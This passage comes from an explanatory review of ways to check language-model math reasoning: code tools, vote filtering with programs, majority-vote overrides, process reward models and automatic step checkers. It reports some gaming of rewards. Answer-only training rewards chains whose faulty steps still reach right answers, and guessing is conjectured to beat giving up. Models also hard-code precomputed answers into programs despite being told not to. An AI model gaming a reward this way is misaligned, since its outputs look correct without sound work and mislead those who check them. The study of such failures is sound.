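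The closest parallel among 2026 studies is *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B model with and without web search and Python on 11,572 questions about images. With the tools, accuracy rose on all six tests, and the model's written reasoning per turn became 60 to 90% shorter. The model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them. Since overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points, about 12% must have changed from wrong to right. The 9.7% overstates the harm from tools, because a model sometimes changes its answer when it is given the same question twice under the same conditions.

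Pan and colleagues then let the model call a tool-free copy of itself to look at the image again. This raised accuracy on every test, by 1.3 to 7.5 points, and used about 5% more reasoning tokens. The model had apparently been overlooking evidence in the image that it could have used.

However, shorter text does not always mean poorer reasoning. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* describes solutions that typically open with a brief but complete outline and then turn to code. Such a solution may be easier to check than pages of hand calculation.

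### Where running code makes steps more reliable

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured single intermediate steps. In their puzzle, a hidden formula has many terms, each depending on three of twelve on-off inputs. The model gets the first terms and 32 examples and must identify the next term. To do so, it must work out the known terms' contribution to each example and cancel it out. With 127 known terms, this can take up to 32 × 127 = 4,064 small evaluations.

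| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

A blind guess is right once in 220 times, so lucky guesses can't explain the results with code. To test whether executing the code mattered, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code, then turned the interpreter off for the next. The models still had the working program in context and could revise their answer three times, but their accuracy stayed below 1%.

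In a separate experiment, Koplow and colleagues varied the number of times the models could run code. With 127 known terms, one run was often enough for the 30B model, while the 4B model needed to run and revise its code several times. This puzzle is almost pure computation once the method is clear, so the experiment cannot show whether code helps with a proof.

Lin and Xu compared a version of Qwen3-8B trained to use Python with the ordinary text-only model on 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool model and 1.8% only by the text model. Even on the most abstract problems, which offer little to compute, the tool model led by about 9 points. Its extra training may explain part of the lead, and with 256 attempts some right answers will have come from faulty solutions.

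Their examples show three ways of using code. A model may turn a problem into a form that a program can search, hand over a long calculation, or test a conjecture. In one case, the model derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically on others and then began an algebraic proof. Many mathematicians use computers this way. Gemini relied on the same kind of numerical check in the problem with six integers, but didn't go on to look for a proof. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) adds that choosing the wrong use, such as treating code as a calculator when the problem calls for an algorithm, can make otherwise sound reasoning fail.

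Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that when models use an interpreter, stronger ones more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Adding examples of this behaviour to the training data improved two of three models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.7% in the reinforcement-learning stage. The third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with standard training.

The benefit also depends on the task. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE-Bench* that tools help more consistently when a question requires looking up information. In mathematics, models still have trouble translating a problem faithfully into code, as they did with PAL.

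### Relying on code too much or too little

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. Second, they used preference training, which uses pairs of solutions to make a model more likely to write the better one. GPT-4.1 wrote the better solution in each pair with the added sentence in its prompt. The model then produced the worse one by rewriting passages of that solution to skip reasoning and rely on the code's output, without changing the final answer.

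| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Step score | Preferred over the ordinary tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6 | 54.4% |
| With the tool | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9 | – |
| With the tool and the added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9 | 52.7% |
| With the tool after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3 | 58.2% |

The added sentence removed most of the accuracy gained from the tool. Preference training preserved that gain and added 0.6 points, or six problems, which could easily be chance. The trained model also left out fewer reference steps, but its step score fell. GPT-5 may have preferred the trained model's solutions partly because of their wording. The prompt for the worse versions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", and the training may have taught the model to avoid them. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole preference,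 though, because the trained model left out fewer steps.

Models can also rely on code too little. Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by smaller open models. In 40 to 60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model that wrote the solution kept its own result. In every combination of model and test, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output.

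One of their problems asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u + (u/2 − 9)², which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which its own reasoning had produced. That is the squared distance from the origin to a point where the curve crosses the x-axis.

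Xu and colleagues' remedy takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its code. If the mean is above a threshold, the software inserts an instruction to trust the code's output and answer from it. Otherwise, it tells the model to think again. The method raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The instruction to trust the output pushes a model in the opposite direction from the sentence that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added. It helps when the code settles the question, as it does for the curve, but on the problem with six integers it could lead a model to accept the incomplete search.

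## Using executed programs to check or replace a vote

A model with a built-in interpreter can base its answer on its reasoning or on its code's output, and it sometimes disregards a correct output. Another approach is to run separate programs after the model has written its solutions and compare the results by a fixed rule. PROVE, a method from 2024, uses programs to discard doubtful chains before a vote. A 2026 study instead replaced the winner of a vote when enough new programs agreed on a different answer. At its best setting, this corrected the vote in 2.59% of cases and made no right answer wrong. The same study found that switching to a more accurate model often brought a larger gain.

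### Filtering a vote with translated programs

Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, tested PROVE on 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions at a temperature of 0.7, each beginning with a short plan. A translator model turns every solution into a Python program, which the interpreter runs. If the program's output differs from the answer in the written solution, PROVE discards that solution. It then takes a vote among the rest, or among all 16 if none is left.

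If s_j is the answer of the j-th written solution and p_j the output of its program, the rule is:

answer returned = argmax over a of Σ 1(s_j = a) × 1(p_j = a), summed over all j

The only change from self-consistency is the second factor, which sets a solution's vote to zero when its program gives another answer.

The table shows what this filter removes from the ten chains in the earlier vote on the duck problem, assuming that each program follows its chain faithfully.

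| Number of chains | What each chain does | Chain's answer | Program's output | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Calculates correctly | $18 | 18 | Yes |
| 1 | Swaps the eggs eaten and the eggs baked | $18 | 18 | Yes |
| 1 | Makes two slips that cancel out | $18 | 18 | Yes |
| 2 | Leaves out the muffins | $26 | 26 | Yes |
| 1 | Sets up 16 − 3 − 4 but works it out as 13 | $26 | 18 | No |
| 1 | Leaves out the breakfast | $24 | 24 | Yes |

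PROVE removes the one chain whose miscalculation changed its answer, so the vote goes from six, three and one to six, two and one, and $18 still wins. It keeps the chain whose errors cancel out, because the interpreter subtracts correctly and gets the same 9 eggs.

The program for the chain with the swapped values would look like this:

```python
eaten_eggs = 4
baked_eggs = 3
eggs_sold = 16 - eaten_eggs - baked_eggs
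answer = eggs_sold * 2
```

The code returns 18, which matches the $18 in the text. The translator copied the swap into the code, so comparing the two results cannot reveal the error.

The filter can change the winner if miscalculations are common. Suppose four chains end in $18 and six in $26. If three of the six set up the right subtraction but miscalculated, PROVE discards those three and $18 wins four to three. If all six left out the muffins, they all pass the filter and $26 wins.

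### How much the filter helped

Toh and colleagues compared PROVE with ordinary votes among 16 chains or 16 programs. PROVE matched or beat the best of these votes every time across 13 models and eight tests. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K, best vote | GSM8K, PROVE | MATH-500, best vote | MATH-500, PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 59.5% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.4% | 68.1% | 8.0% | 17.4% |
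| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.1% | 73.0% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 83.2% | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 93.2% | 62.8% | 65.6% |

The large gains for weak models are hard to interpret, because a stronger model translated their solutions into programs. On GSM8K, Phi-3-mini wrote the programs for all 13 models. When it translated a faulty solution by Llama-2-7B, it may have written a program that solved the problem correctly, and the solution would then have been discarded because the two answers differed. Phi-3-mini was the only model that checked its own solutions on GSM8K, and it gained 0.9 points. On MATH-500, the much larger GPT-4o translated the solutions of every model.

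A translator that departs from the solution can also catch misunderstandings. In one of Toh and colleagues' examples, a solution uses three zebras instead of four, but the program uses the correct number. In another, a solution gives the sum of $4.20, $9.45 and $1.35 as $15.10 instead of $15.00, an arithmetic error that any faithful translation would expose.

Toh and colleagues also measured the filter's errors on a random sample of 5,000 right and wrong solutions. It kept 97.3% of the right ones and 33.9% of the wrong ones. If these rates held for every question, the right answer could win with little more than a third as many chains as the leading wrong answer, since 0.339/0.973 ≈ 0.35. For example, if 5 chains gave the right answer and 11 gave the same wrong one, the filter would keep about 4.9 and 3.7 of them on average.

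The filter is probably weaker when it is most needed, which is when a wrong answer wins the vote. Such an answer often comes from a misreading that many chains share, and a faithful translation repeats the misreading.

The errors on 50 GSM8K questions that Llama-3.2-1B got wrong with both methods support this. Calculation errors accounted for 20% of the wrong answers from the ordinary vote and none of those from PROVE. Misunderstandings rose from 68% to 82%, and missing steps from 12% to 18%. In about ten cases, the filter apparently removed a miscalculated answer, but another wrong answer won the vote.

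### Replacing the winner of a vote

PROVE can return only an answer that at least one chain has reached. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested methods without this restriction on three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. They used 150 competition questions, 30 from each of five contests, taken from MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. Two of the contests, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, are for high-school students with a strong interest in mathematics (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

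Each model first answered a question 16 times, and the most frequent answer won. Ma and Zhang then collected eight new answers and replaced the winner only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. They tried every k from 5 to 8. Missing answers and crashed programs did not count toward any answer, so k = 8 required all eight attempts to produce the same answer.

The new answers came from more chains by the same model, programs by the same model, or chains by another model. The model wrote each program from the question instead of translating an earlier chain. The program had to compute the answer, for instance by searching all cases or solving equations, and the model could not run code while writing it. Ma and Zhang excluded programs that only printed a number. In one illustration, a vote on an AIME question chose 9, but seven of the eight programs returned 83. The rule then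 returns 83 for k up to 7 and keeps 9 for k = 8.

They call any change to the winning answer an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so

accuracy change = (rescues − regressions) / cases

Ma and Zhang took three separate votes per question for each of the three models, for a total of 1,350 cases. With programs and k = 5, their rates correspond to 38 rescues and 9 regressions. Accuracy rose by (38 − 9)/1,350, or 2.15 percentage points. The table gives all figures per 100 cases.

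| New answers that must agree | Rescues by programs | Regressions by programs | Accuracy change, programs | Accuracy change, new chains by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 | +2.15 | +0.74 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 | +2.59 | +0.15 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.52 | 0 | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 | +1.70 | 0 |

Raising k from 5 to 6 barely changes accuracy but removes all the regressions. It is therefore the better choice for a user who would rather leave an error uncorrected than replace a right answer with a wrong one.

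The 95% confidence interval for the gain at k = 6 runs from 1.0 to 4.4 points. The absence of regressions in 1,350 cases is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were independent, because the three votes per question share the same eight programs. At k = 8, programs overrode votes on only eight different questions.

### Answers missing from the sample

The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7%. Choosing better among those responses could therefore add at most 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so methods that select from the sample, including PROVE, could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

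Generating new answers avoids this limit, but sampling more chains from the same model rarely changed anything. The next table shows the effect of the eight new answers at k = 6 when the vote was wrong.

| Result of the eight new answers | New chains | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few usable answers | 8.9% | 40.1% |
| Answers too divided | 65.8% | 35.6% |
| Agreed with the wrong vote | 24.7% | 6.5% |
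| Agreed on a different answer | 0.7% | 17.8% |

New chains confirmed a quarter of the wrong votes, as expected when a model repeatedly produces the same wrong answer. Programs confirmed far fewer, partly because many did not produce a usable result. Even among cases with enough usable answers, programs confirmed only about 11% of wrong votes, compared with 27% for chains.

At k = 6, about a third of the programs' overrides replaced one wrong answer with another. In total, the programs corrected about 12% of the wrong votes. The large share of unusable results suggests that better code could raise this figure, though the programs that now fail might still give wrong answers even if their results were usable.

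### Why programs can make different errors

Exact calculation explains part of the difference, but a program can also use a simpler method than a chain. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 2 or 3. A chain may add the 500 multiples of 2 to the 333 multiples of 3 and answer 833, without subtracting the 166 multiples of 6 that it counted twice. A program can test each number in turn and return 667, so the model doesn't need to correct for double counting.

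Programs introduce their own errors, such as a loop that stops one round too early. They also share some errors with chains. If the model overlooks the words "or 3" in the question, both its chain and its program will give 500.

In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang tested whether running the code matters. They executed a set of programs and also had the model predict what each would print. Execution led to 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to none. This fits the PAL experiment in which Codex did badly without an interpreter, but the 15 overrides come from only five questions.

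Ma and Zhang warn that a successful run does not show that the program solves the original problem. Their main comparison does not isolate the effect of execution, so it cannot show how much of the 2.59-point gain comes from the interpreter.

### A chain and a program with the same answer

If chains and programs tend to make different errors, a match between them should be better evidence than a match between two chains. Suppose a chain and a program are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match 10% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases and both give the same wrong answer in 0.4%, so an answer on which they agree is right more than 99% of the time. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent.

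Now suppose the model misreads 10% of the questions in a way that leads both methods to the same wrong answer, but each method is still right 80% of the time overall. They agree on the right answer in about 71% of cases and on a wrong one in about 10%, so a matching answer is right only 88% of the time.

In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternated between sampling chains and programs, normally stopping when an answer from a chain matched an answer from a program. They tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, on 500 questions from each of five tests, including GSM8K, MATH and FinQA.

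| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among chains | 84.6% | 40 |
| Vote among programs | 82.9% | 40 |
| Vote among chains and programs combined | 85.6% | 40 |
| Stop at the first match between the methods | 85.4% | 4.3 |

In 78.6% of cases, the first chain and the first program agreed, so two samples were enough. Stopping when the first two chains agreed gave significantly lower accuracy, which supports the idea that agreement between a chain and a program is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement between two chains.

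Saparkhan and colleagues also report that a matching answer was "safe" in more than 99% of cases. They count an answer as safe if it was right or if a full set of 40 samples would also have produced a wrong one, so the share of right answers could be lower. The figure shows that stopping early rarely loses a right answer that further sampling would have found.

When both methods gave the same wrong answer, they had usually misinterpreted the question in the same way. Some solutions confused the year an investment breaks even with the first year of profit, as Chen and colleagues' program for the lemon tree did. Others used the wrong column of a table or applied a repeated pay rise only once. Taking more samples seldom corrected these errors.

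Another complication is that reasoning models often work out the answer before writing the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three such models on scheduling, logic and planning problems. The prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning chains contained attempts to solve the problem.

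Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 9% copied some or all of the chain's answer. Some only printed it, while others searched for a solution but had part of the chain's answer written into the code. When the chain's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were right, while 32% of the 84 programs that worked out the answer independently were. Another 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the chain.

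So a match is weaker evidence if the model worked out an answer before writing the program, even when the program does its own calculation. Ma and Zhang's programs may have the same weakness, since their prompt allowed the model to think first. Excluding programs that only print a number still leaves those with part of an answer built in.

Amonkar and colleagues largely prevented this on two sets of scheduling problems by hiding the values until the program ran. The model received names such as Person1 and T1 instead of actual people and times. This cut the amount of text devoted to solving the problems by 97% without lowering accuracy. In the duck problem, hiding the values would stop a model from writing 18 into the program, but the model could still forget to subtract the eggs for the muffins.

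### Letting a model choose

Another option is to have a model choose between a chain and a program when their answers differ. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2023 with one chain and one PAL program per question, giving the model the question and both solutions.

| Model | Chain | PAL | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% |

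These are GSM8K scores. If Codex's program is treated as the default answer, the published figures imply that the procedure corrects about four wrong answers and replaces fewer than one right answer with a wrong one per 100 questions. Repeating the procedure and taking a vote improved accuracy further. With five rounds, ChatGPT reached 88.2%, the same as a vote among 80 chains, at about a sixth of the cost.

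ChatGPT also chose better between different methods than between similar ones. When it chose between two chains, accuracy stayed at 80.8%. A perfect choice could have added 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.6 points available with a chain and a program. Accuracy didn't improve mainly because ChatGPT picked the right chain only 52% of the time, compared with 60% when it chose between a chain and a program.

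However, the order of the two solutions strongly affected the result. When exactly one solution was right, Codex chose the chain 72% of the time if it came first and 17% if it came second. With the chain first, Codex's accuracy was 69.9%, lower than with PAL alone. The table uses the better order for each model. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the order but still favoured the first option.

Ma and Zhang also found that a model was unreliable at choosing among answers. When they had the larger gpt-oss-120b choose among R1-8B's five most frequent answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on their test data but fell by 1.1 points on their development data.

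### Comparison with a stronger model

A method that improves a weak model may be a poor use of computation if a better model is available. With a vote among 16 responses on Ma and Zhang's 150 questions, Qwen3-30B scored 84.2%, gpt-oss-20b 81.3% and R1-8B 69.6%. Switching from R1-8B to gpt-oss-20b therefore gains 11.7 points, more than four times the average gain from programs. Switching from gpt-oss-20b to Qwen3-30B gains 2.9 points, about the same as the average gain from programs.

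The problem is clearer when a stronger model overrides the vote. Correcting R1-8B's votes with eight responses from Qwen3-30B raised accuracy by 14.0 points, to 83.6%, at k = 5. But a plain vote among the same eight responses scored 84.0%, without any of the 16 responses from R1-8B. Combining gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B, in either direction, did not clearly improve on Qwen3-30B alone.

Ma and Zhang conclude that users should try a more accurate model before adding overrides to a weaker one. This advice applies less to programs than to help from another model, because a user who already has the best available model can still ask it for programs. The average gain of 2.59 points includes Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three models, but the gain may be smaller for models that solve nearly all the questions.

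## Scoring the steps instead of the answer

Votes and executed programs compare final answers, so they can't distinguish a faulty chain from a sound one when both end in the same number. Telling them apart requires judging the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the founding comparison between training a model on final answers and training it on steps. On GSM8K, both kinds of training produced about the same number of wrong answers. But among correct answers, 19.8% had a faulty step behind them when the model was trained only on answers, compared with 11.4% when it was trained on steps.

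### Two ways to train the same model

Both versions started from the same 70B model. Uesato and colleagues trained one on steps by having it imitate the written solutions that come with GSM8K. They trained the other on answers by giving it five worked examples and having it write 96 chains for each training question. They kept every chain with the right final answer, whatever its steps, trained the model on those chains and repeated the procedure. Training on answers needs much less labeled text, since a final answer takes 1 to 4 tokens per question and a written solution takes hundreds.

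In the test, each model again wrote 96 chains per question, and a majority vote chose the answer. The software then picked one chain at random from those that reached that answer. For each model, annotators read the chosen chains for 200 questions that the vote had answered correctly. This directly estimates how often a user of plain voting would see a faulty chain behind a correct answer.

| Trained on | Chain and answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
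|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Plain vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Plain vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Steps | Vote weighted by a model trained on answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps | Vote weighted by a model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answers | Vote weighted by a model trained on answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The models in the first two rows can score nearly the same on answers but differ on steps because final-answer accuracy counts both questions solved soundly and questions answered correctly through faulty reasoning. Out of 100 questions, the model trained on steps solved about 69 soundly and got another 9 right through faulty reasoning, for a total of 78. The model trained on answers solved about 61 soundly and got another 15 right through faulty reasoning, for a total of 76.

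Keeping only chains with right answers removes most errors, because most wrong steps in arithmetic lead to a wrong number. It cannot remove errors that leave the final number unchanged, and training on the kept chains makes those errors more likely too. In one example, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day. It then generated two nonsensical statements, that he "goes out 6 face masks" a day and that a single day contains two days, before multiplying by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

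Ren and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the shortcuts they found in 2026 models. If training rewards only the final answer, guessing a result and checking it always beats giving up. They present this as a conjecture and have not tested it by training a model.

The annotators in the 2022 study often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both annotators marked it, the error rates are 4.8% for training on steps and 7.9% for training on answers. If one annotator is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. Training on steps has the lower error rate either way, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Answer feedback also did little harm to the steps of a model that had already learned from written solutions. It lowered the model's share of wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of faulty steps rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance.

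### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model is a language model that reads a question and a solution and predicts after each step whether the solution is still correct. Its training data needs a label on every step. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. Removing unreliable annotations left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

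An outcome reward model works the same way, except that every step is labeled correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. The next table compares these labels with the step-by-step labels for two of the duck chains.

| Step | Label from the final answer | Label from an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| She eats 4 and bakes with 3. | Correct | Incorrect |
| 16 − 4 − 3 = 9 eggs remain. | Correct | Incorrect |
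| 9 × 2 = 18. | Correct | Incorrect |
| She eats 3 and bakes with 4. | Incorrect | Correct |
| 16 − 3 = 13 eggs remain. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 13 × 2 = 26. | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The model's score for a step is the probability it assigns to the word "correct". In Uesato and colleagues' version, the score after the last step covers the whole chain, because the label says whether all the steps so far are correct. Other process reward models score each step separately, and users then multiply the scores or take the lowest one. If w_j is the resulting weight of chain j, the weighted vote is:

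answer returned = argmax over a of Σ w_j × 1(a_j = a), summed over all j

The software then shows the chain with the highest weight among those that reached the winning answer.

Suppose a model writes seven chains for the duck problem. Four leave out the muffins and end in $26, two contain no errors and end in $18, and one swaps the number of eggs eaten with the number baked and also ends in $18. A plain vote returns $26, by four to three. The scores in this table are invented, and each chain's weight is the product of its three step scores.

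| Chains | Reading the quantities | Eggs left to sell | Price | Weight per chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, $18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.458 |
| 1 with swapped values, $18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 4 without the muffins, $26 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.972 |

The weighted vote returns $18, by 1.62 to 0.97, and shows one of the sound chains. But this depends on the reward model giving a low score to the step that leaves out the muffins. If that step scored above 0.5 instead of 0.3, the four chains' scores would total more than 1.62 and $26 would win again.

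In the 2022 experiment, weighting by step scores cut wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%, and cut the share of right answers with faulty steps from 11.4% to 3.5%. When the system also declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, 2.7% of its remaining answers were wrong.

The outcome reward model did almost as well, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels more often (85%) than the answer-based labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the right answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

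The outcome reward model could also improve training. Faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when Uesato and colleagues trained the model with five worked examples on the chains that the reward model scored highest, instead of on all chains with a right answer.

### Finding an error and repairing it

A weighted vote chooses among finished chains without correcting their errors. Correcting a chain requires finding the wrong step and writing a better one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them, and labelled the first mistake in each.

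One chain sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. The fourth step omits "hypochlorite", but the final answer has all four words in the right order. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model, correctly located the mistake, or recognized that there was none, in only 52.9% of the chains.

In the second half of the experiment, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistake. The software cut the chain just before that step, sampled up to eight replacements, stopping when one differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

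| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |

Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the number of corrected answers on most tasks. Even with this help, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. The random control also shows that part of the gain comes from making a second attempt.

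Some right answers come from chains with a faulty step, and rewriting that step can change the answer. The procedure therefore improves accuracy only if the model starts with enough wrong answers. On the shuffled objects task, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%, a rough figure because the losses on this task come from only three of 45 chains.

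Tyen and colleagues estimate that a checker must correctly locate 60 to 70% of mistakes for the repairs to be worthwhile. A small model they trained to find mistakes beat a larger prompted one on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%.

Another approach, from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling et al., 2023), makes each step easier to check by having the model number its premises and name the ones each step relies on. A model then judges each step using only those premises, so the rest of the chain cannot affect the judgment. The method discards any chain with a step that fails the check and takes a vote among the rest. For the duck chain with 13 eggs sold, the check would catch the error only if the step cited the sentence about the muffins. If it cited only the 16 eggs and the breakfast, the subtraction would look valid.

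### How well automatic checkers do now

ProcessBench, the collection in which experts marked the earliest error in 3,400 solutions, also serves as a test for automatic checkers. A checker has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step and b the share of sound solutions that it passes, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

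A checker that passes everything has b = 100% and a = 0, so it scores 0. One with a = 60% and b = 90% scores 72%.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models scored between 26.6% and 42.1%. General models that were simply told to look for errors often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9% and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9%.

The weak reward models were trained on automatic labels. One of them, Math-Shepherd, estimates the quality of a step by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often the final answer is right. A step that swaps Janet's 3 and 4 eggs would get a top score, because nearly every continuation still reaches $18. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5%, compared with 31.5% for Math-Shepherd.

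In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to science and logic. They had annotators mark the first error in 3,595 solutions by 15 models and tested 13 process reward models and 11 general ones. Where the table shows an arrow, the first F1 score is without a long reasoning chain and the second is with one.

| Checker | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
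|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4% → 84.4% | 63.8% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% → 81.0% | 55.4% → 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% → 80.1% | 50.1% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 76.5% | 36.7% → 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3% | 37.4% |
| Universal-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 77.8% | 28.7% |
| VersaPRM (process reward model) | 51.5% | 34.1% |

The specialised models have caught up considerably in mathematics since 2024, but little of that ability carries over to other subjects. VersaPRM, which was also trained on subjects outside mathematics, loses the least of the three. The drop for all checkers may be partly due to longer solutions, which make it harder to identify the exact step where an error occurs. Solutions average about 14 steps in LSR-Ben, compared with about 7 in ProcessBench.

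None of these checkers matches o1-mini's 2024 score on ProcessBench, though the prompts and settings may have differed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels for hard problems may be wrong. Wrong labels would lower even a perfect checker's score, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little. Models more capable than those in the table may do better on science and logic.

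Checkers differ in the kind of mistake they make. In solutions with an error, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged an earlier, sound step 41.7% of the time and missed the real error 18.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged a sound step less often (16.6%) but missed the error more often (56.7%). Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two types. The four best general models missed wrong calculations more often than any other kind of error (36.3%), at least without a long reasoning chain. An interpreter could catch many of those with very little computation.

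### What checking costs

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce. For LSR-Ben, an annotator spent about 10 minutes on each solution and earned $2 for it. Three annotators labeled each of the 3,595 solutions, which took about 1,800 hours and cost about $21,600, not counting discarded solutions or time spent discussing disagreements. Labeling harder mathematics requires annotators who are scarcer and more expensive.

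An automatic checker uses computation every time it runs. Checking each step separately with a written explanation takes the most computation, since 40 chains of five steps require 200 checks per question. Tyen and colleagues found that more checks per chain also led to more objections to sound chains. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, each independently, it will reject about half of all sound 14-step solutions.

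False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty solutions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 GSM8K solutions with right answers, about 35 have faulty steps if the rate in ProcessBench applies. The checker flags 28 of those and about 97 sound solutions, so more than three quarters of its warnings are false. On the hardest olympiad problems, about half of the solutions with right answers have faulty steps, so around 90% of the checker's warnings would be justified.

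### Majority answers as training rewards

While some researchers collected labels for steps, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models without labelled data in *TTRL*. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses the majority vote as a reward. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Each chain that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other chain gets 0. Training makes the rewarded chains more likely, and the procedure repeats with the updated model.

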